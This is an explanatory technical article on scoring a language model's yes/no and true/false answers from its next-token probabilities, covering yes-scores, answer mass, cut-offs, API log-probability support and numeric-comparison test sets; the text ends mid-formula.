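# Reading true/false and comparison answers from a language model's next-token probabilities

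## How a language model's next-token probabilities can answer a question

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Chatbots write their replies by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities. If someone asks a model whether 7 is greater than 5, it computes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" before it generates a reply, and anyone with access to those two numbers can take the larger as the answer. Researchers have used this method since at least 2020 to test what models know, check their answers and get rough forecasts from them. The method takes little compute and gives a number rather than just a word, but it relies on assumptions that fail for some models and some questions.

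### Tokens, logits and probabilities

These pieces of text are called tokens. In English, a token is often a whole word with the preceding space attached, and sometimes only part of a word. Other languages are split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Each token has its own index number in the model's vocabulary, so the same word can have different numbers depending on its capitalization and whether a space comes before it. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) lists the numbers for models of the LLaMA family, where "yes" is 3582, "Yes" is 8241, and the same two words with a space in front are 4874 and 3869. The model gives each of these four tokens its own probability.

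For a given context the network first computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If u(w) is the logit of token w, its probability is

P(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49, so the probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. That list is the next-token distribution. Most software reports it as log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these numbers,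 so "all" would appear as roughly −0.82.

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the sum in the formula cancels. In the toy case, "all" is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as probable as "the", whatever the logits of the other words. So comparing "Yes" with "No" gives the same result however the remaining probability is split among the other tokens.

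To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the network again, repeating until the model produces a special end token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the same context always gives the same text. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the toy case "the" would come out about one time in three. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The program divides all the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. A temperature of 10 gives the four words almost equal probabilities. Chat systems mostly sample, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive, which is one reason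 the same question can get different answers.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A language model's next-token probabilities depend heavily on how the developers trained it. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text and so may not continue a question with an answer. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that continued the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." People who work with base models therefore end the prompt with a cue such as "A:" or "Answer:". The training text is full of question-and-answer lists in which an answer follows such a cue.

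Instruction tuning trains the base model further on requests paired with suitable responses. Developers usually then have people or other models rank pairs of responses, and train the model to favour the preferred ones. An instruction-tuned model will normally answer a question without a cue, though it may begin with a pleasantry or by restating the question. Developers train reasoning models further, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and these models learn to write out their working at length before answering.

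*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, who trained one base model at each of two sizes and developed the other models from it. Olmo 3 Instruct replies directly, so its first token after a question begins the reply. Olmo 3 Think writes a thinking trace before its final answer, so its first token begins the trace.

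### Generating an answer or comparing two probabilities

Given the prompt "Is 7 greater than 5? Answer:", a language model might generate "Yes", "Yes, 7 is greater than 5", "7 is the larger number", or "True". A person or a second program then has to work out whether the text means yes or no. An evaluator can instead run the model once over the prompt and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Jurafsky and Martin introduce classification by language model this way. After the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", they compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative".

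Suppose that "Yes" gets a probability of 0.90 and "No" gets 0.06, with the remaining 0.04 spread over everything else. The evaluator takes "Yes" as the answer because it is more probable. The evaluator can also divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for both answers, which gives a yes-score of about 0.94. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, defines a model's probability of answering yes as this ratio.

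Reading an answer from next-token probabilities saves computation because it needs only one forward pass (one run of the network over its input), whereas a written reply needs another pass for every token after the first. It also leaves no text for a parser to misread. The resulting score is graded, so it preserves differences that a written answer can hide. Yes-scores of 0.94 and 0.55 would both produce "Yes" under greedy decoding, but an evaluator who has the scores can rank questions by them or set the cut-off somewhere other than one half.

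The next-token distribution gives the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at once, without sampling noise. Asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers would only estimate them. If the true probability of "Yes" is 0.9, that estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A "No" with a probability of one in ten thousand would almost certainly never appear in the sample.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much the variance of a model's average test score falls when an evaluator reads probabilities instead of sampling answers. The average varies because some questions are harder than others and because sampled answers are partly random. Reading probabilities removes the variance from random sampling, because a question on which the correct token has probability p scores exactly p instead of a random 1 or 0. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere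 between 0 and 1, the per-question variance is 1/12 from difficulty and 1/6 from sampling, so reading probabilities cuts the total by two thirds. Sampling two answers per question and averaging their scores cuts it by one third, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths, with the reduction approaching two thirds as the number of samples grows.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get the same benefit. Greedy answers do not vary between runs, but greedy decoding in effect rounds every p to 0 or 1. In the same example, this raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of single sampled answers. The rounding can also shift the average. If p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean is 2/3, but the greedy score is 3/4. An evaluator who reads the probabilities but keeps only the most likely word does the same rounding and loses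 the statistical gain.

### What the comparison assumes

All of this assumes that the next token is the answer. If the model is about to begin its reply with "Sure", "The" or a formatting mark, "Yes" and "No" may together have only a few thousandths of the probability. One will still usually be more probable than the other, but it may not match the answer in the model's full reply.

Most of the work in writing the prompt goes into making the assumption true. *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of decisions that models make without reasoning, illustrates current practice. Its system message instructs the model to reply with only the label of its answer, a yes/no question ends with "Reply yes or no.", and the prompt stops where the assistant's reply begins. The evaluators read the probabilities at that point and add those of the capitalised forms to those of "yes" and "no".

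The method also assumes that the model can answer without writing out intermediate steps. This is surely a safe assumption for comparing 7 and 5, but less so for "Is 17 × 23 greater than 400?" Many people would want paper to work out that the product is 391. A model that has to answer in its next token must work it out within one forward pass, though it might succeed easily if it could write down the steps. A wrong score on such a question therefore shows that the model failed to solve it in one pass, but not whether it could solve it with written steps.

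*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), a study of logical consistency, requires an immediate YES or NO because sampled answers depend on the rule for picking tokens as well as on the model's reasoning ability, and because written rationales can be unreliable. It lists as a drawback that this may underuse the model's reasoning. Miller recommends next-token probabilities only for tests that don't use written reasoning.

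Both assumptions can fail for reasoning models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes their output as a thinking phase between two tags, followed by an answer phase. The first token after the question therefore starts the thinking phase. Some of these models let users turn thinking off, but others do not. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, has a minimum thinking budget of 128 tokens.

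An evaluator can instead let the model finish its reasoning and read the probabilities where the answer begins. *System1-Arena* does this with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. But this loses much of the method's appeal. The model again has to generate text, the score depends on the particular reasoning it generates, and that reasoning has often already stated the conclusion, so the final token does little more than repeat it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether models update on evidence as probability theory requires, uses normalised "Yes" and "No" probabilities for non-reasoning models and asks reasoning models to state a probability in words.

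This method also requires access to the model's next-token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole distribution, but a customer of a closed model gets only what the provider returns.

### From GPT-3 to present use

The method became familiar with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested a single model on dozens of tasks without retraining it for each. They put worked examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 (few-shot), or one example (one-shot), or only an instruction (zero-shot). On multiple-choice tasks, they compared the likelihoods that the model gave to the possible completions, usually per token to avoid penalizing longer answers. They handled two-way classification the same way, giving the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False"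 instead of 1 and 0. The names matter because the model learned its probabilities from ordinary text, in which a statement is much more often followed by "False" than by a bare zero.

GPT-3's developers used the comparison to mark tests. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied the probability itself, using models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of each. They called the probability of "(A) True" P(True). They first took the proposed answers from existing multiple-choice tests, using one correct and one incorrect answer for each question. The largest model's probabilities matched the actual frequency of true answers quite well, except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident.

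Kadavath and colleagues then gave the models a harder task, which was to judge answers the models themselves had generated to problems including trivia questions, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to sit near 50% and was a poor match for how often the answers were correct. Adding examples improved this match more than it improved how well P(True) separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Still, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than its answers in general. They described P(True) as indicating whether the model "believes" an answer, which is a larger claim than the measurement needs.

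A blog post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3* (2023), brought the recipe to a wider audience. He wrote out a question about the future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would be president of Russia at the end of that year, put "[Yes/No]" after it, and compared the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "No" and "no" as the next token. He specified that this meant reading the probabilities directly, not asking the question a hundred times. He also considered comparing the likelihoods of two whole sentences, one saying that Putin would be president and the other that he would not. But he noted that the negative sentence is a word longer and might score lower for that reason alone, and that GPT-3's interface did not appear to supply likelihoods for whole sentences.

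Sempere also tried asking GPT-3 to write out a percentage, using a template that walked the model through historical base rates. He judged the probabilities overall to be "quite mediocre as of 2023-02-06" and stopped refining them. This was his impression of both approaches together, and the post reports no scores against outcomes. The questions were also forecasts, so a poor probability may result from the model's limited ability to predict the future as easily as from the way the probability was obtained. His verdict should therefore be weak evidence against the method for questions with settled answers.

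Later models have done better on other kinds of question. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) includes open models scored by likelihood on sets of two-way decisions. On one set, Gemma-4-31B reached an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 94% of the time. On the same set, Qwen3.6-27B reached 0.93 and Mistral-Small-24B reached 0.83.

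## Turning a yes/no question into a score

To get a score from a yes/no question, an evaluator words the question, chooses the position at which to read the probabilities, and lists the tokens that count as "yes" and as "no". The evaluator then adds up the probabilities for each answer, records the combined total, and divides the "yes" sum by that total. A cut-off turns the score back into an answer. Errors usually come from reading at the wrong position or leaving tokens off the list. The division hides these errors because it gives a normal-looking score even when both sums are tiny.

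### Wording the question and finding where the answer begins

The question should have one right answer and leave the model little choice about the form of its reply, as in "Is 7 greater than 5? Answer yes or no." Mills and colleagues worded their prompts differently for the two models in their benchmark, to match each model's instruction tuning. The prompt for Flan-Alpaca opened with "Answer the following yes/no question." The prompt for Vicuna described an assistant that always gives a simple yes or no, and ended with the label of the assistant's turn followed by "Answer:".

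Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The pattern of these markers, called the chat template, differs between model families. Without the template, the prompt doesn't resemble the text the model was tuned on, and the model may continue the question instead of answering it. If the prompt uses the template but stops before the marker that opens the assistant's turn, that marker may be the most probable next token. It is safest to use the developer's template and read the probabilities immediately after that marker. Some evaluators also write the first words of the reply themselves, which is called prefilling.

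Even with a correct template, the next token may not be the answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that open-weight models give each integer when asked for a random number. With its default template, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B put a probability of 0.99965 on the token that opens its reasoning and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ on all the valid integers combined. Ansari closed the reasoning block in the template before reading the probabilities, and cautions that the results may not carry over to the model's normal thinking mode.

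The answer also comes several tokens into the reply when an application asks for JSON, a data format in which the reply might be {"answer":"no"}, as many applications do. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user had asked the model to score a text from 1 to 10. The model almost always wrote 8, yet in the list of token probabilities the user inspected, 7 was about 1,600 times as probable as 8. The probability of 7 was only 15 billionths. Another user suggested that the list was for the position just before the number, where a space had nearly all the probability. That seems likely, and adding up the digits' probabilities would have revealed the problem, because the total would have been close to zero.

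### Listing the answer tokens and adding them up

The same word can have several different tokens, as with the four LLaMA numbers for "yes" and "Yes". A reasonable list includes "yes", "Yes" and "YES", each with and without a leading space, and the same six forms of "no". Only one token can come next, so we can add the probabilities of each word's forms.

The end of the prompt determines which form gets most of the probability. After "Answer:", the natural continuation is "Yes" with a leading space, because a space normally follows a colon and most tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) join it to the next word. Directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a reply normally begins without a space. A prompt that ends in "Answer: ", with the space already typed, is awkward because the next token has to be the bare word, which seldom appeared in that position in the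 training text. Ansari scored both forms of every integer and summed them, warning that either form alone gives a plausible but wrong result with nothing in the output to flag the error.

If two spellings on the list have the same token number, they count once. Some tokenizers split "YES" into two pieces, so its first piece may also begin other words. The two sides should match, because if "YES" is on the list and "NO" is not, the score leans toward yes regardless of the question. Adding synonyms such as "Sure", "Correct" or "Right" would raise the total, but they are riskier than spelling variants because "Sure", for example, can open a reply that ends in "no".

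The variants matter less when the prompt fixes the answer's format tightly. In the same forum thread, a second user asked GPT-4o whether a cashew apple is a berry and required a lower-case answer in JSON. At the answer's position, "no" had a probability of 67.9% and "yes" had 32.1%, while the capitalised "Yes" had about 0.0003%, so leaving out the variants would have made no visible difference. A looser prompt can easily split the probability between "Yes" and "yes", in which case leaving one out matters a good deal.

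### The yes-score, the answer mass and the log-odds

Mills and colleagues define two quantities from the logits. If u(t) is the logit of token t after the prompt, then

yes-score = Σ exp(u(t)) over the yes tokens / Σ exp(u(t)) over the yes and no tokens

answer mass = Σ exp(u(t)) over the yes and no tokens / Σ exp(u(t)) over the whole vocabulary.

The first formula gives the same yes-score whether an evaluator starts from logits or probabilities. The second is the summed probability of all the answer tokens.

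Suppose the three "yes" variants have probabilities of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.03, and the three "no" variants have 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The yes variants add up to 0.45 and the no variants to 0.30, so the answer mass is 0.75 and the yes-score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Each pair of spellings has a yes-to-no ratio of 3 to 2, so any one pair would also give a score of 0.60, but the ratios seldom match like this in practice. The first pair alone would give an answer mass of 0.50 instead of 0.75.

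The log-odds express the same comparison on another scale:

log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = ln(0.45 / 0.30) ≈ 0.41.

Log-odds of zero mean that yes and no are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that yes is more likely. The yes-score is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), so ranking questions by either measure gives the same order. Log-odds are more useful when the model is confident. Yes-scores of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost alike, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9, a tenfold difference in the odds. With one token on each side, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. In the cashew example they are −0.75 for GPT-4o and −2.25 for GPT-4.1, which gave "no" a probability of 90.5%. Both values are multiples of 0.25, probably because the servers compute logits in a low-precision number format. Scores from such a server can tie even when the unrounded values differ slightly.

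Now suppose "yes" has a total probability of 0.003 and "no" has 0.001. The yes-score is 0.75, higher than in the first example, but the answer mass is only 0.004. The model would begin its reply with something else 996 times out of 1,000, and the score describes only the other four. The score might still favor the correct answer, but we can't tell from the score alone, so the answer mass belongs beside it in any table of results.

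Ansari used a corresponding total, the probability that the model writes a valid integer and then stops, to decide which results to keep. Ansari dropped rows with a total below 0.0001, where the proportions between integers are ratios of near-zero numbers. This removed 1,247 of 12,325 rows, about a tenth. For the main comparisons between models, Ansari required a total of at least 0.10. Instruction tuning didn't guarantee a high total. When the range was 1 to 30, totals for the instruction-tuned conditions that Ansari kept ran from 0.211 to nearly 1, and Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefilled reply stayed below 0.0001 at every range. A yes/no test in which the typical mass is 0.98 could reasonably use a stricter limit than 0.10.

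### Why the winner can differ from the greedy answer

Summing the probabilities of each answer's variants can favor a different answer from the single most probable token. If "Yes" and "yes" have probability 0.25 each and "No" has 0.40, the yes-score is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.56, but greedy decoding writes "No".

Both results are valid. The sum gives the probability that a reply sampled at temperature 1 begins with some form of "yes", while greedy decoding picks the single most likely token and ignores that "yes" is split between two spellings. Lowering the temperature favors "No". At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so the two forms of "yes" contribute 0.0625 each, or 0.125 together, against 0.16 for "No". "No" overtakes the combined forms of "yes" when the temperature falls below about 0.68. An evaluator who compares yes-scores with replies from a system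 that runs at a low temperature should therefore expect some disagreements caused by spelling alone.

### Where to put the cut-off

The natural cut-off is a yes-score of 0.5, or log-odds of zero. Mills and colleagues used it when they checked their models on questions with known answers. It is the right choice if the model is not biased toward either word, which is a strong assumption.

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) applied 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring rule to 189 interviews and compared the results with a standard questionnaire. In typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. At the fixed threshold, however, Qwen would have flagged 24% of people and Mistral 80%, compared with 30% for the questionnaire. The study used symptom scales rather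 than yes/no questions, but a yes-score can also rank cases well and have a badly placed cut-off.

An evaluator can also allow an answer of "uncertain". *Coherence Under Commitment* describes a rule in which the evaluator asks the model whether a statement follows from some premises, and separately whether its negation does. The statement counts as true only if its yes-score is at least 0.60 and at least 0.10 above the score for the negation. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-3B gave definite answers to 7.4% of 204 logic problems and TinyLlama-1.1B to 79.4%, so accuracy means little without the share of questions that received a definite answer.

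Scores can shift slightly between machines. *Coherence Under Commitment* presents the method as fully reproducible, which holds as long as the software and hardware stay fixed. Ansari ran the same models on two computers with different number formats, and the most probable integer was the same in 96.2% of the 3,715 distributions compared. Lin found a larger effect from running Qwen2.5 7B as a compressed 4-bit file with a different software library, which changed a median of 21% of decisions. The exact model file and software therefore belong in the record along with the prompt and token list.

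A short run of ordinary sampling is a good check on the code. Ansari drew 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B and found a valid integer in 14.4% of them, close to the computed 15.0%. The most common integer was 15 by both methods, making up 58.7% of the valid replies in the sample and 57.9% in the computation. A wrong token number or a missing variant would usually cause a much bigger gap.

### Answers of several tokens

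When an answer has more than one token, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Equivalently, it is the exponential of the sum of their log-probabilities. *Coherence Under Commitment* gives this rule for any model that splits "YES" or "NO" into several tokens. Temperature acts on each token separately, so the evaluator has to apply it at each position and cannot rescale the product afterward.

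It is often enough to compare the probabilities of the first token where the options differ. Kadavath and colleagues use the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", which both begin with a bracket, so the comparison starts at the letter. Once the letter is fixed, the remaining tokens are usually close to certain.

When the answer is a number, Ansari multiplies the probability of its digits by the probability that the model stops after them, because one number can be the beginning of another. Suppose a model that writes numbers digit by digit gives the first digit "1" a probability of 0.50. After that "1", it stops with probability 0.20 and writes "7" with probability 0.60. The answer 1 then gets 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, because most of the 0.50 leads to 17 and other longer numbers. If the model stops after "17" with probability 0.95, the answer 17 gets 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 0.29, so 17 scores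 higher than the answer 1.

Ansari counts both the model's end markers and a newline as stopping, since a base model completing a list of questions and answers ends its answer with a newline. This can count a chat model as having stopped when it would have continued on a second line. The result is also a lower bound, because a model whose tokenizer has a single token for "17" could still write it as "1" and then "7", and Ansari doesn't count such spellings.

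For yes/no questions, the stop factor is usually a bad idea because it would exclude valid answers such as "Yes, 7 is greater than 5". It is useful when one permitted answer is the start of another, as "greater" is of "greater or equal".

### What to score: words, letters or whole statements

The choice between yes/no and true/false depends on whether the prompt is a question or a statement. Using a statement, as in "7 is greater than 5. True or false?", avoids the ambiguity of some negative questions. "Yes" to "Isn't 7 greater than 5?" means that it is, but "yes" to "Is 7 not greater than 5?" could mean that it is or that it isn't. With either pair, a model may be biased towards one word whatever the question, and evaluators have to measure and correct that bias separately.

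The option letters "A" and "B" are single tokens in nearly every vocabulary and can stand for answers of any length, but the model must keep track of what each letter means, and it may favour one letter. Lin had models rate symptoms on a four-step scale labelled A to D, then reversed only the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". The share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Ratings given as digits ranked people better, with a median AUROC of 0.78, against 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters. The effect may be smaller on a yes/no question, because two options leave less room for confusion than four. I still expect letters to have no advantage where plain words will do.

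The order in which the prompt names the options can matter as much as their labels. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes tests in which someone draws a marble from a bag with known numbers of two colours, and the model completes the sentence with one of the colours. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all the probability on purple, whatever the numbers. When it listed white first, the model picked the more numerous colour 99 times out of 100. A careful evaluator therefore tries both "Answer yes or no" and "Answer no or yes".

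It is also possible to do without an answer word and compare two opposite statements. The log-probability of a whole statement is the sum over its tokens,

log P(statement) = Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens),

and the evaluator takes the more probable statement as the model's answer. This removes any preference for "yes" and works with base models that don't answer questions. Its weakness is length. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a longer statement tends to lose, as Sempere noted of his sentences about Putin. Compare "7 is greater than 5" with "7 is not greater than 5". If "not" has a probability of 0.05 after "7 is", the rest of the negative statement must be 20 times as probable as the rest of the positive one just to draw level.

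Dividing a statement's log-probability by its number of tokens, as Brown and colleagues did for most multiple-choice tasks, reduces the bias against longer statements but can reverse the result. For example, a six-token statement with a log-probability of −12 scores higher than a seven-token statement with −13. Their per-token averages are −2.00 and −1.86, so after dividing, the longer statement scores higher. It is better to write statements of equal length, such as "7 is greater than 5" and "7 is less than 5". The shared opening adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference depends only on "greater" or "less" and the words that follow. Even then, "greater than" may score higher simply because it is the more common phrase.

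Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this kind of direct measurement with prompts that ask the model for a judgment. Direct measurement generally did better on tests of linguistic knowledge, and they concluded that a failure under prompting doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. A sentence's probability is a better measure of whether it is grammatical than of whether its arithmetic is correct, since people write plenty of false sentences and rarely have reason to write that 7 is greater than 5.

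### Which commercial interfaces return log-probabilities

By late 2026, several of the strongest closed models return no usable log-probabilities.

OpenAI still offers the feature, with restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a customer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each output position but may receive fewer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so the method can't be used with those two. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

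A model may fail to return top-token probabilities even when its documentation says it supports them. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error to any request for two or more top tokens, while GPT-5.1 handled five. GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A small trial request can reveal such failures before a large experiment, at little cost.

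Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as "Ignored", so the request goes through without an error and the reply omits the numbers. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, connects to Anthropic's models, but they are not on its list of models with log-probabilities. That list has Google's Gemini from version 2.0 on, OpenAI's models, and some open models hosted by Fireworks and Together.

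Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, and LangChain, which makes software for connecting to models, documents a limit of 20 candidates per position. But J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the same request worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Another user reported that Google's newer programming interface has no fields for them (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). For xAI's Grok models, the software company Pydantic documents an option for up to 20 top tokens.

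Whole-statement scoring is even harder through these services. OpenAI's setting covers only the tokens the model writes, and the evaluator's statement is part of the prompt. In practice, evaluators need open-weight models to score whole statements.

### When an answer token is missing from the list

A list of the 20 most probable tokens, out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, will often lack one of the answers. Each missing token can have at most the probability of the last one listed. Suppose "Yes" has 0.95, the twentieth token has 0.0001, and three forms of "no" are missing. Together they have at most 0.0003, so the yes-score is at least 0.9997. The missing tokens can't change the answer, but they leave the log-odds uncertain. The log-odds are at least 8.1 but could be 10 or 20, so the evaluator can't rank this question against others with similarly extreme scores.

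When the answer mass is low, tokens missing from the list can leave the answer in doubt. If "Yes" has probability 0.003 and the last token listed has 0.002, the three missing forms of "no" could have a total probability of anything from zero to 0.006, so the yes-score could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. Treating the missing tokens as zero would give a score of 1 and infinite log-odds. It is better to report the range, or to drop the question and count it as dropped.

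Some interfaces return only the probability of the token the model wrote. If that token is "Yes" at 0.90, all other tokens together have 0.10, so the yes-score is at least 0.90. With "Yes" at 0.40, the remaining 0.60 might belong to "No" or be spread over many other opening tokens. According to Google Cloud's reference, the chosen token may be missing from the list of top candidates, so an evaluator should read both the chosen-token and top-candidates fields.

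If a model accepts changes to its logits, sampling is a fallback for estimating the yes-score. OpenAI lets customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Adding the same large number to every answer token leaves the ratio of yes to no unchanged and prevents other replies, so the share of "yes" replies estimates the yes-score. With a hundred replies and a true score of 0.60, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. This method can't recover the answer mass, which is the total probability the model gave to the answer tokens before the change, because every reply now starts with one of them.

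## Testing the score on numerical inequalities

Inequalities between whole numbers, such as "7 is greater than 5", are good questions for testing whether a model's yes-scores are accurate, because their answers are beyond dispute and don't change with time. There are about 81 million ordered pairs of different four-digit numbers, so a program can write new questions for every test, and a model is unlikely to have seen many of them in training. The numbers 1 to 9 give only 72 ordered pairs, too few to supply new questions for every test, but an evaluator can test them all.

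Swapping the numbers also turns a true inequality into a false one while keeping the same words and length. If the model gives "Is 7 greater than 5?" a much higher yes-score than "Is 5 greater than 7?", the difference can't come from the topic or from how common the words are. Most factual questions lack this property. Replacing Paris with Lyon in "Is Paris the capital of France?" changes the answer from yes to no, but it also replaces a very common name with a rarer one.

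### Building the test set

A sound test set includes each pair of numbers in both orders, which makes exactly half the items true. This isn't quite enough if every question uses "greater than", because the first number is then the larger one in every true item. A model could get a perfect score by checking whether the first number is larger, without taking any account of the relation it was asked about. Adding "less than" removes this shortcut, as the four questions about 7 and 5 show:

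| Question | Correct answer | Model that always answers yes | Model that ignores the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 > 5? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is 5 > 7? | No | Yes | No |
| Is 7 < 5? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is 5 < 7? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both shortcuts now get two questions out of four.

Carelessly built test sets can contain patterns that reveal the answer. Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, rejected an existing set of number comparisons partly for this reason. Its "neutral" items, in which one sentence neither supports nor contradicts the other, were all made by swapping the two sentences of a "true" item, so a model could learn to recognise the swap without comparing any numbers.

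The evaluator should also sort the items into bins by digit count, because a number with more digits is always larger and the model may be able to answer by comparing only the lengths. Most bins should therefore contain pairs of numbers of equal length.

Most random pairs are easy to compare. Two random four-digit numbers have different first digits 89% of the time. A program that compared only the first digits, and guessed when they matched, would be right on 94.4% of such pairs. Comparing the first two digits would raise this to 99.4%, since only about 11 pairs in 1,000 have the same first two digits. A test of whether a model uses all the digits has to include close pairs on purpose, such as 4,731 and 4,738.

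Results also need separate bins for each notation, because models do much worse on some decimals and on pairs that mix notations. A single average would hide both these failures and the good results on plain integers.

Finally, the test should use several wordings. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked for either the larger or the smaller of two quantities, and put the quantities either before or after the question ("Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, which is larger?" or "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"). Accuracy was generally higher when the quantities came last. An evaluator who used only one wording could not tell how much it affected the score.

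### Why the gap between the numbers matters

Sorting comparisons by the gap between the numbers comes from psychology. People take longer to decide which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are closer together (the distance effect), so comparing 1 with 2 takes longer than comparing 1 with 9. They also take longer when the numbers are larger but the same distance apart (the size effect), so comparing 8 with 9 takes longer than comparing 1 with 2. The ratio effect, which combines the two, is that people decide faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one increases.

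Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for these effects in six models of 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They measured the cosine similarity between the internal vectors that each model computed for the numbers 1 to 9, and assumed that more similar vectors would correspond to slower human decisions. Because they did not ask the models to compare anything, their results are neither yes-scores nor accuracies.

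The distance effect was strong on this measure. A straight line relating similarity to distance had an average R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The average R² was 0.79 for the ratio effect and 0.65 for the size effect, though the latter reached 0.84 when the numbers were written as digits. These fits look better than they would on individual pairs, because Shah and colleagues first averaged all pairs at the same distance, which left only eight points for the line. The fits show that small models represent nearby numbers similarly, but not whether this makes the models' answers less accurate.

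*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested current open models on items ranked along dimensions such as city population. When the models answered without written reasoning, accuracy was higher for items six ranks apart than for adjacent items in 82 of 110 combinations of model and dimension. The pattern reversed in 15 of 22 models on a separate test of in-context learning, so it isn't a general rule for how models compare things.

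Sasaki and colleagues provide a good template for gap bins. They measured the gap as the difference between the logarithms of the two quantities, and sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 bins of 277 or 278 each. The bins were symmetric around zero and narrower near it. For bare numbers a and b, this measure is

gap = log₁₀(a) − log₁₀(b),

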